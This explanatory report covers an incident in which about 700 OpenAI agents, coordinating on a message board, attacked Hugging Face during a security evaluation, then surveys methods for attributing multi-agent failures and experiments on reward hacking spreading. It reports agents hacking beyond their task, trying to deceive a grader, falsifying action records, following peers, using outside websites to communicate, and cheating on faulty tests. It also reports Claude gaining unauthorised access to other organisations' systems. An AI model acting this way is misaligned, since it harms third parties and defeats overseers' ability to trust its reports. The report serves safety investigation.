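In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had contained "an AI agent that compromised their infrastructure", but also said that several models were involved. Hugging Face had described one agent system acting through many short-lived computing environments. At the end of July, after Hugging Face had published a fuller post-mortem, Fortune (2026) was still reporting on what "the agent" had been trying to do. To the company under attack, hundreds of agents that share tools and credentials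 look much like one very active intruder.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. A few agents gave orders to many others. One of them, whose name began with PHASEONE, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators learned that "PHASEONE" referred to an agent only when they had the fuller set of traces; on their first two visits, they had thought it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects.

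With 700 intruders instead of one, an investigator has to explain why so many joined as well as what was wrong with them individually. Participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent's first success against Hugging Face. The agents were nearly all copies of one model, so they shared whatever weakness it had, but they had also read one another's messages. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A common cause and conformity therefore both contributed, which investigators could have learned only from the traces.

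A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### Why the agents did it

In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must obtain a hidden answer by exploiting a particular weakness in a piece of software. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

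Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a shortcut that gave them the correct answers, but they did not trust it. The published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that the grader would read their traces and fail them for cheating. Many agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader, and the attack on Hugging Face came from that search. OpenAI's version of the grader did not read traces, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. In STAMP's terms, they had a wrong process model of the grader. Each agent's run ended when it submitted, so it never received the feedback that would have corrected the mistake.

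Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. The categories overlap. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The main motive was learning about the grader for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after solutions. In August it still called looking up solutions a main reason, but also described the mistake about the grader. The classification is only weak evidence that the grader was the main motive, because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check it and found the two motives hard to tell apart.

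Impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if it spread the tasks evenly, more than 4,000 of them must have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 used the board. OpenAI's data suggest that time was another factor, since agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to find the board and take part. Training probably contributed too. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating and by communicating through improvised channels, and that the more serious forms of both had become more common as training went on.

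All of these are contributing conditions. The trigger was a request for help that one agent posted on the evening of 8 July. Preventing that message would have achieved little, because other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier.

This failure is only partly emergent. Single agents were already cheating, and someone who inspected one of them closely could have seen that. But Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information about the grader for the others, which makes sense only in a group.

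The investigators could not test any of these causes by rerunning the evaluation with one thing changed, because OpenAI had locked away the main model. In a related experiment, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI describes some of this work as preliminary, but the results suggest that the absence of these safeguards was an important condition.

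### What weakened the evidence

The AI readers made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that they could not have done the job in the time they had without AI.

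A further problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A second reading by a model from another developer would have helped. This need not have exposed OpenAI's records, because an open-weight model can run on a company's own machines, as Hugging Face had shown in July.

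In at least 96 traces, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified the record of an action. The first AI search for deception did not detect this, and a later search designed to find it still missed some cases. The observed falsifications were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the grader rather than people. A complete falsification might leave no sign, but Wijk and colleagues reply that they would then expect to see some intermediate attempts, and they found none. Their argument is fair, though it relies on the same imperfect searches. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter the board.

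The traces also lacked times for individual actions, so the order of events is partly an estimate. Wijk and colleagues inferred the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by nine hours.

The narrow scope probably matters more than any of these defects. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI investigated and responded. A search for root causes would focus mostly on the training and on OpenAI's investigation and response, and the main account of both is OpenAI's own. Some of what OpenAI published is unflattering, such as the decision of 27 June, which makes its account more believable but not necessarily complete.

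### Was the inquiry independent?

There is a strong case that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, held all the records and supplied the model that read them. It also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the drafts' emphasis and tone in response. The private version included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so readers have to rely on paraphrases of the others. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction.

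In their defence, the investigators took no payment and stand by their conclusions. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. Their handling of the evidence is more persuasive than these assurances. They measured how much was missing, reported it in a draft that OpenAI read, and received the missing traces. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have had less than a third of the relevant activity and would not have known about the falsified records.

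The investigators' conclusions about the agents therefore deserve a good deal of trust, though they call them preliminary. They offer no conclusions about OpenAI's own conduct. A shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), repeats that safeguards and the company's response were out of scope. This gap became more important on 4 September, when Reuters reported that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to examine a wider pattern of agent activity and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

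### What other searches missed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a different problem with using AI agents to read traces. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 traces in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of traces in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR. The missed traces contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

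The first search had therefore found at most three-quarters of the incidents. The AI readers seem to have overlooked this set entirely rather than misread it, so reading the 141,000 traces more carefully would not have helped. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million traces and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is reassuring only to the extent that the search reliably recognises incidents, which its size doesn't show. One way to measure that reliability would be to hide some known incidents among the traces and count how many the search finds.

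The fourth incident resembles OpenAI's in that the model had an impossible task and no accepted way to stop. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the model accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in the evaluation software prevented this. The model then targeted someone else's machine. Because models from two companies overstepped their bounds under this condition, the condition is a good candidate for a root cause.

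A group outside the companies, the Nightingale collective, also identified more than 15,000 edits by agents over roughly two months on a little-used German programming wiki (Fortune (2026)). On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman cited six sets of independent investigators in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reporting that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites to communicate. They described this activity as closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing the most serious cases first and had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face incident.

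Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the evidence is unconfirmed. The volunteers can read what the agents wrote, but for most of the new sites they cannot tell which company was running the agents. To find out, they would need to match the posts with records that the companies hold, as Hugging Face's records were matched with OpenAI's in July.

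## Can software name the agent and the step responsible?

Wijk and colleagues had a language model do most of the reading, but they still had to study the important passages of the OpenAI traces themselves. For smaller failures, researchers have tried to automate the whole search for the cause. They call this failure attribution. It takes the trace of a failed task and identifies one agent and one step as responsible.

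### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let τ be the trace of a failed task, and let τ′ be the trace that would have followed if the agent acting at step t had done the right thing there. Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The mistake at step t is a decisive error if

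Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Steps before t stay as they were, and later steps change to fit the correction. If a trace contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the responsible step as the earliest one from which every possible continuation ends in failure. The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

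The two definitions can point to different agents. Suppose a team has to report the population density of a town with 84,000 people and an area of 40 square kilometres, which is 2,100 people per square kilometre.

1. The planner asks for the two figures and tells the checker to compare them with their sources.
2. The searcher swaps two digits and reports 48,000 people.
3. The calculator divides by 40 and gets 1,200.
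4. The checker approves the figures without opening the sources.
5. The planner submits 1,200.

Correcting step 2 would have saved the task, and so would correcting step 4, because the checker would have caught the swapped digits. Both are therefore decisive errors, and the earliest-error rule selects the searcher at step 2. Chen and colleagues' definition selects the checker at step 4, because failure became inevitable when the checker missed the error. The team could still have succeeded after step 2, since catching such errors was the checker's job.

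Applying either definition takes more human judgement than a reader might expect from the notation. The planner could have submitted 2,100 at step 1 from memory, so the first definition works only if someone has already decided which steps were mistakes. The second is hard to apply because a language model might do almost anything next, so failure is rarely strictly inevitable before the end. Chen and colleagues deal with this by asking which agent was responsible for catching the error.

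### How people label failures

To test a method, researchers need failed traces labelled with the agent and step responsible. MAST, a widely used collection, classifies failures but doesn't locate them. According to *MASIF* (2026), Cemri and colleagues examined 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure, covering ambiguous specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. People who applied the categories independently reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

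Agreeing on a step is harder. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures on questions that require searching the web and reading files. In 126 of the traces, an algorithm had assembled the team of agents, and none of these traces is longer than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and run to as many as 130 steps. Three experts divided up the traces, marked one agent and one step in each, and classed 15% to 30% of their own answers as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, then reviewed one another's work. The process took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per trace. The experts judged whether a correction would have saved the task, but did not rerun the systems to check.

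Other benchmarks use slightly different targets. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) reports that AgentRx has 115 annotated traces and that its target is the earliest critical failure from which the agent did not recover. The LongRCA benchmark contains 1,140 human-reviewed traces that average 156 steps.

Chen and colleagues measured how well their experts agreed before any discussion. On 220 failures from three systems, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale like MAST's. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement. They asked three experts to work separately through 289 traces and mark every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% had marks from all three, and 56% had a mark from just one. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. In one example, one expert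 thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another thought it reasonable to begin by writing code.

Experts disagree more when asked to identify every contributing step than when asked for the most important one. But if experts dispute a label, a method whose answer differs from it isn't always wrong.

### What fuller records add

The traces in Who&When show what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. If the population task were recorded this way, an investigator couldn't tell whether the planner's instruction reached the checker. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from the agents' outputs alone.

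Their own benchmark also records each agent's inputs, along with background information such as its settings and the design of the system. With the complete record, their best method that did not rerun any of the system named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Removing both the inputs and the background information lowered accuracy to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, and removing only the background information lowered it to 23%. The failures and the method were the same each time, so the difference must come from the records. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy only slightly, from 30% to 33%.

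### How the methods work

The simplest method is to show a language model the trace and ask which agent and step caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions. In the first, the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first that looks wrong, which may be a slip that another agent later corrects. In the third, it decides which half of the trace contains the error, then keeps halving that part until one step is left. A single wrong decision in this third version rules out the correct step. A trace of 52 steps takes about six decisions, and a model that gets each one right 80% of the time would get all six right only 26% of the time.

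AgentRx includes a method that checks each step against rules. It turns instructions and tool descriptions into conditions that the steps must satisfy, tests the steps in order, and records each violation with the evidence for it. A language model then uses this record to pick the critical step. In the population task, a rule that every figure must match its source would flag step 2, and a rule that the checker must open the source would flag step 4. People can easily audit the record, but it would not show a bad plan if the plan broke no rule.

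*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of which steps depended on which. A language model first lists the steps that look wrong. For an earlier step p and a later step q, it then considers whether q would have happened without p, and whether p was enough to cause q. The method draws an arrow from p to q only if p was both necessary and sufficient for q. The model uses the graph to propose a decisive error, then follows the arrows in both directions to see whether correcting a nearby step would have helped more.

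In one case described by Wang and colleagues, a team of agents had to find the character missing from a computer program and answered "k" instead of a backtick. A web-browsing agent brought back incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinating agent passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution at step 12. The method first blamed step 9, then settled on step 12. Wang and colleagues argue that the missing definitions were recoverable, but the invented solution misled the steps that followed.

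*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, modeling how errors spread. Its method, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back through the steps that supplied its information. It then goes forward through those steps and marks where an error entered, where an agent passed it on, and where someone corrected it. In the population task, the calculator at step 3 only passed on an error, since its arithmetic was right. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Each search selects up to two candidate steps, and a language model judges which correction would have saved the task. Without the loop search, step accuracy on Who&When's short traces fell from 50% to 33%.

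*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also works back from the final result, but it finds related steps with simple text matching, such as the same unusual number appearing in two places. It gives a language model those steps in detail and the rest in outline, and the model answers in a single call. On the LongRCA traces, this used less than half as much text as giving the model everything.

### Scores in 2025 and in late 2026

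In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several recent models directly which agent and step were responsible for a failure. The table compares one of their results with other scores on Who&When. Each cell gives the percentage of traces for which the agent was correctly identified, then the percentage for which the step was.

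| Method | Language model | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 29.1 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 4.2 |
| Whole trace at once, 2025 | GPT-4o | 54.3 / 12.5 | 55.2 / 5.3 |
| One step at a time, 2025 | GPT-4o | 35.2 / 25.5 | 34.5 / 7.0 |
| Direct question, October 2026 (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 / 50.8 | 82.1 / 35.7 |
| EMFA, October 2026 | GPT-4o | 66.7 / 50.0 | 74.1 / 32.8 |
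| CoLFA, November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.4 / 52.4 | 65.5 / 32.8 |

In 2025, asking a model about the whole trace at once did worse than chance at finding the step responsible for a failure in short traces. By late 2026, the best methods found that step in about half of short traces and a third of long ones, and named the right agent in at least two-thirds of cases.

Small differences between the newer rows mean little. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, which makes attribution easier, but Liao and colleagues did not. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long traces, so each long trace accounts for 3.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had their highest step score on the long traces, 39.3%, but it beat the newer Opus 5 by only one trace.

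Better models explain only part of the progress. EMFA reached its scores with GPT-4o, the model that did so badly in 2025. Luo and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the 58 long traces. It found the right step in only 2 of them with the 2025 prompt for reading a whole trace at once, but in 17 with a prompt that guides it through causal reasoning in a single pass.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that models also contain relevant information that their answers don't reflect. They trained a simple classifier to pick out the failing step from the internal activations of Qwen 7B, a small model. On the short traces, the classifier was right 48% of the time, while the model itself was right 14% of the time with the best prompting method. But the classifier had an advantage because it was trained on other labelled traces from the same benchmark, and it could have picked up regularities such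 as where errors tend to occur.

Accuracy falls on longer traces. On the LongRCA traces, Luo and colleagues' best result without the correct answers was 24% for the exact step and 36% for coming within five steps of it. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (September 2026) suggests that models stop searching too early. It covers 50 failures whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on F1, which penalises both missed causes and false ones, and 0.61 when the researchers kept prompting it to look for evidence it had not yet examined.

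Unfamiliar systems are a problem too, at least for trained methods. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that found the right agent in 81% of traces and the right step in 63% on a benchmark similar to its training data. On Who&When, which it was not trained on, the figures were 46% and 20%.

### When two mistakes interact

Interactions are a more serious problem for the definitions. Suppose a trace contains two mistakes, A and later B, and the outcome is either right or wrong.

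If the failure needs both mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, so both are decisive errors. In the population task, for example, the wrong figure did harm only because the checker missed it. The benchmark rule selects A because it came first, while Chen and colleagues' definition selects B because the failure was still avoidable until then. Neither answer is wrong, but each leaves out the other necessary mistake.

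Now suppose that either mistake alone is enough to make the answer wrong. The searcher reports the wrong population, and the calculator independently uses the wrong area. Correcting only one still leaves a wrong answer, so neither mistake is decisive and the definition identifies no step. Later steps are supposed to change to fit a correction, but a later mistake must remain unless it resulted from the corrected one. If correcting a mistake also fixed every later mistake, the first mistake in any trace would always be decisive, even if another agent soon corrected it.

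Wang and colleagues noticed that sometimes no single correction is enough, and they redefined the decisive error for such cases as the step whose correction helps most. To measure this, they correct the steps cumulatively from the beginning. The gain from step t is

gain(t) = S(t) − S(t − 1)

where S(t) is the similarity between the right answer and the answer that a language model expects after the correction of steps 1 to t. When either mistake is enough, correcting A gains nothing and correcting B as well gains everything, so B receives all the credit. When the failure needs both, A receives it all. The result depends on the order of the corrections. (Shapley values avoid this by averaging over every order.)

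| | Earliest decisive error | Failure becomes inevitable | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure needs both A and B | A | B | A |
| Either A or B is enough | None | A | B |

Their graph has a related weakness. If a later step needed both A and B, neither was sufficient by itself, and if either would have been enough, neither was necessary. Applying the two tests strictly would therefore delete the arrows in both cases, even though these are the interactions that an investigator of an emergent failure wants to see. A language model may apply the tests more loosely, but then the arrows no longer match their definition.

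Benchmarks obscure these difficulties because every trace must have a label. Zhang and colleagues report that in many of their traces several agents made mistakes, and the experts had to pick the most severe. Some labels may therefore mark the mistake that looked worst, even if correcting it would not have saved the task.

Jiang and colleagues allow for shared responsibility by defining the answer as a list of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and kinds of failure. On a benchmark where a trace may have several faulty agents, their model had an F1 score of 0.86 for identifying the agents, but only 0.32 when it also had to match each agent to the right kind of failure.

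In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them and test whether language models produce a similar ranking. On long traces, the best single model scored 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing scores 0.13. Combining models from different developers raised this to 0.50, which supports the idea that a second model should have read the OpenAI traces. The researchers conclude that earlier scores were low because the benchmarks accepted only one right answer. That is probably part of the reason, but a ranking can also earn partial credit, so the two kinds of score are hard to compare.

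Even a correct list of mistakes doesn't show how they combine. If the list contains A and B, the failure may have needed both, in which case an engineer can prevent it by fixing one, or either may have been enough, in which case the engineer has to fix both. Traces of successful tasks could help distinguish these cases, because if A occurred in many successful runs, A alone is not enough to cause the failure. *MASIF* studies errors that do not decide the outcome, in both successful and failed traces, whereas the benchmarks for failure attribution contain only failures.

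### From small teams to open populations

The results come from small teams of agents that worked on one task for one owner. Much of what made attribution possible there is missing when many independent agents interact.

When a team of agents works on a task with a right answer, an investigator can use that answer to tell whether the team failed. But the agents on OpenAI's message board each had their own task, and they harmed Hugging Face, which had set none of those tasks. An investigator could instead define failure as any agent entering Hugging Face's systems. But about 700 agents took part in the attack, and if one had held back, others would probably have gone ahead. This is the same problem as when either of two mistakes is enough to cause a failure, but with hundreds of mistakes, so there may be no decisive error to find.

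The definitions also assume that one agent acts at a time. The agents on the board acted simultaneously, and their traces had no timestamps for individual actions, so it may be impossible to tell which of two errors came first.

The available records also differ. The volunteers who search public wikis for agents' posts can see only what the agents wrote. A similar restriction in Chen and colleagues' experiment cut step accuracy from 30% to 17%, even though the investigators knew which agents belonged to the system and had all their outputs in order.

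Finally, the methods look for a mistake, and an emergent failure may not contain one. Given the Amazon booksellers' price history, a method that must return a step would have to pick one day's price change, even though every price followed its seller's rule. Liao and colleagues' search for loops comes closest to what is needed, but it too returns the step that started or sustained the loop.

The lesson about inputs should apply to other systems too, because it is hard to explain an agent's action without knowing what the agent had read. These methods should also help people decide what to read first, provided that people check the answers. Counts of how often each agent is blamed may be more reliable than individual verdicts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all three ways of asking correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible in Magentic-One, although they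 usually got the step wrong.

In a large population of agents, comparing traces may be more useful than analyzing any single one. For example, finding the decisive error in one agent's trace could not have shown that OpenAI's agents mostly discussed unsolved tasks.

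## How can a suspected interaction be tested after the fact?

Most failure attribution methods rely on reading a trace to judge causes. An investigator can instead test a suspected cause through replay, by running a recorded episode again, usually with one thing changed. If the investigator removes a suspicious message and the failure disappears, the message looks like a cause, but the failure might have disappeared anyway because agents rarely do the same thing twice.

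In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems that worked on web tasks, then reran each task three times without changing anything. A rerun produced the same failure only 68% of the time, and all three reruns did so in 41% of cases. Most of the other reruns failed differently. Of 54 successful runs, 39 failed at least once in three reruns.

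The language model in these tests ran at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most likely next word. The output of hosted models still varies at that setting, partly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which slightly changes the arithmetic (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). Small differences then grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

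### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose that a failure happens in 30% of reruns that include a suspicious message and in 10% of reruns without it. A single rerun without the message will probably succeed, but so will a single rerun with it, so one success shows almost nothing. The number of runs needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

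where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 30% and 10%, the top line comes to 2.46 and the bottom to 0.04, so the investigator needs about 62 runs in each group. Telling 30% from 20% takes more than 290 in each.

### Restoring the moment before the failure

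Rerunning a long episode from the beginning is wasteful, since many runs will never reach the situation that matters. Luan and colleagues built a system that restarts the agents and answers their requests with recorded responses until a chosen step, then lets them continue live. This raised the share of reruns with the same failure from 68% to 81%.

A restored state can be wrong without obvious signs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tools fail at random, and had a fixed program continue from each one. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position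 in the stream of random numbers that decided which tools failed. Restoring that position made all 24 states match the original. Comparing only the copies with each other would have missed the problem, as would comparing the final results, which were the same every time.

Whether a replay counts as successful also depends on what is compared. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs. By their strictest check, they reproduced 42 runs, or 68 when they reset the random numbers before every step. Most of the additional mismatches without the reset were in printed text about login tokens. When they compared only the final databases and test results, the difference between replaying with and without the reset fell from 26 runs to four. In one case, two reconstructions passed every check, but the same request then changed their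 databases in different ways.

Investigators can allow for chance recoveries by borrowing the placebo from medicine. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a language model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state just before that step, substitutes the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The effect of the repair is

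success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

which removes recoveries that would have happened anyway, along with any effect of the restart itself. On 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from by themselves, the best of 13 models achieved an effect of 51 percentage points.

A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the original cause. In one of Luan and colleagues' failed tasks, agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. They never found the weather records, but in one rerun they correctly guessed 30% from general knowledge. Replay can also exaggerate the importance of early steps, because rerunning from step 2 gives the agents another chance to avoid a fatal decision at step 9. Shah therefore looks for the latest step from which a rerun still changes the outcome.

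### Changing two things at once

Changing one thing at a time can't show whether two factors interact. For that, an investigator needs four groups of runs: one with both factors A and B present, as in the original episode, one with only A, one with only B, and one with neither. If v is the failure rate in each group, the interaction contrast is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) describe a positive result as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. If the result is zero, the two effects add up. The table shows the contrast for a failure that needs both factors and for one that either factor alone can cause.

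| Factors present | Failure rate if both are needed | Failure rate if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| **Interaction contrast** | **+1** | **−1** |
| Shapley value of A, and of B | ½ | ½ |

The last row gives the Shapley value, a popular way to divide credit that comes from game theory. To calculate it, one adds the factors one at a time, notes how much each changes the result, and averages over every possible order. With two factors, the one added second gets all the credit if the failure needs both, and the one added first gets it all if either is enough. Each factor comes first in half of the orders, so both get one half in either case. Shapley values may be a fair way to split a bill between two companies, but an engineer can't tell from them whether fixing one fault would prevent the failure.

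Testing an interaction takes more runs than testing a single factor. Suppose the failure rate is 30% with both factors present and 10% with only one or neither. The interaction then adds 20 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 95 runs in each of the four groups, or 380 in total, compared with 124 for the simple comparison above. The number of groups also doubles with each additional suspected factor, so ten factors give 1,024 combinations, and investigators have to choose which pairs are worth testing.

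A factor can be something other than a single agent. An investigator of the attack on Hugging Face could treat the message board as one factor and the impossible tasks as another, then run the evaluation with both, either or neither. This test doesn't depend on finding a decisive error, which such a failure may not have. However, OpenAI's staff would have to run the test, and the company has locked away the main model.

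### Causes that fail the "but for" test

All these tests rely on the "but for" rule, also used by lawyers, that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. A well-known weakness of the rule is that it can miss a cause when something else would have produced the same result. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by this rule her throw was not a cause.

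Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation (the causation of one particular event) that deals with such cases. The version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows the investigator to hold some facts as they actually were while imagining that the suspected cause had been different. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, the bottle still shatters whichever facts we hold fixed, so his throw was not a cause. The definition also requires that a cause contain nothing superfluous, so Suzy's sneeze does not count as part of it.

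The same reasoning applies to two agents with stolen passwords. If the first copies a company's files and the second would have done so an hour later, neither is a cause under the "but for" rule, but the first is under Halpern's definition. The definition also allows a group of events to be a cause. When a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, no single vote changed the result, but any eight of the winning votes together count as a cause, since the result would have changed if those eight voters had switched. The definition also distinguishes the two cases in the table. Lightning and an arsonist's match were each a cause of a forest fire that needed both, but if either would have been enough, the cause was the two together and each was only part of it.

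One objection is that the answer depends on how the investigator describes the episode. In the forest fire example, either lightning or the match could have started the fire. If the description has separate variables for a fire from lightning alone, from the match alone and from both together, then lightning and the match each become a cause in their own right. Halpern regards this as a virtue because it moves the argument to which details we care about. That seems reasonable in philosophy, but two companies in a dispute would each choose the description that suited them.

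The definition also produces some odd results. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote will make it harmless. By the definition, the bodyguard caused the victim's survival, although the victim would not have been in danger without the antidote. Halpern handles such cases by adding judgements about what is normal. The definition has been through several versions, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve rival definitions. Halpern accepts that no definition can be proved right, and claims only that a definition can be useful.

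Halpern's definition has two restrictions that matter more for AI agents. It covers only systems without feedback, though an investigator can often get around this by treating each day's price, for example, as a separate variable. It was also designed for systems in which the same causes always have the same effects. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, tries to extend it to systems that involve chance. Even with that extension, the investigator has to learn from another source what would have happened under different conditions. The definition is most useful for deciding who was responsible for a past event, but the interaction contrast is usually more informative for preventing another.

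### Spread or a shared tendency?

Agents that read about cheating on OpenAI's message board often went on to cheat. They may have learned it from one another, or an existing tendency to cheat may have led them both to the board and to the cheating. The second explanation is plausible because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

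Researchers can separate these explanations by deciding which agents see the cheating, instead of letting them find it. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In most of the experiments, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier work.

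In one experiment, live teams filled this file themselves. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This doesn't prove that cheating spread between teammates, because they worked on the same problem, and some problems may make cheating more likely than others.

In later experiments, Vaid wrote the file. Groups of agents received the same problems and instructions, but only some groups had a file containing an accepted cheat. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, seeing one cheat in the file raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, an effect of 52 percentage points. With the older GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

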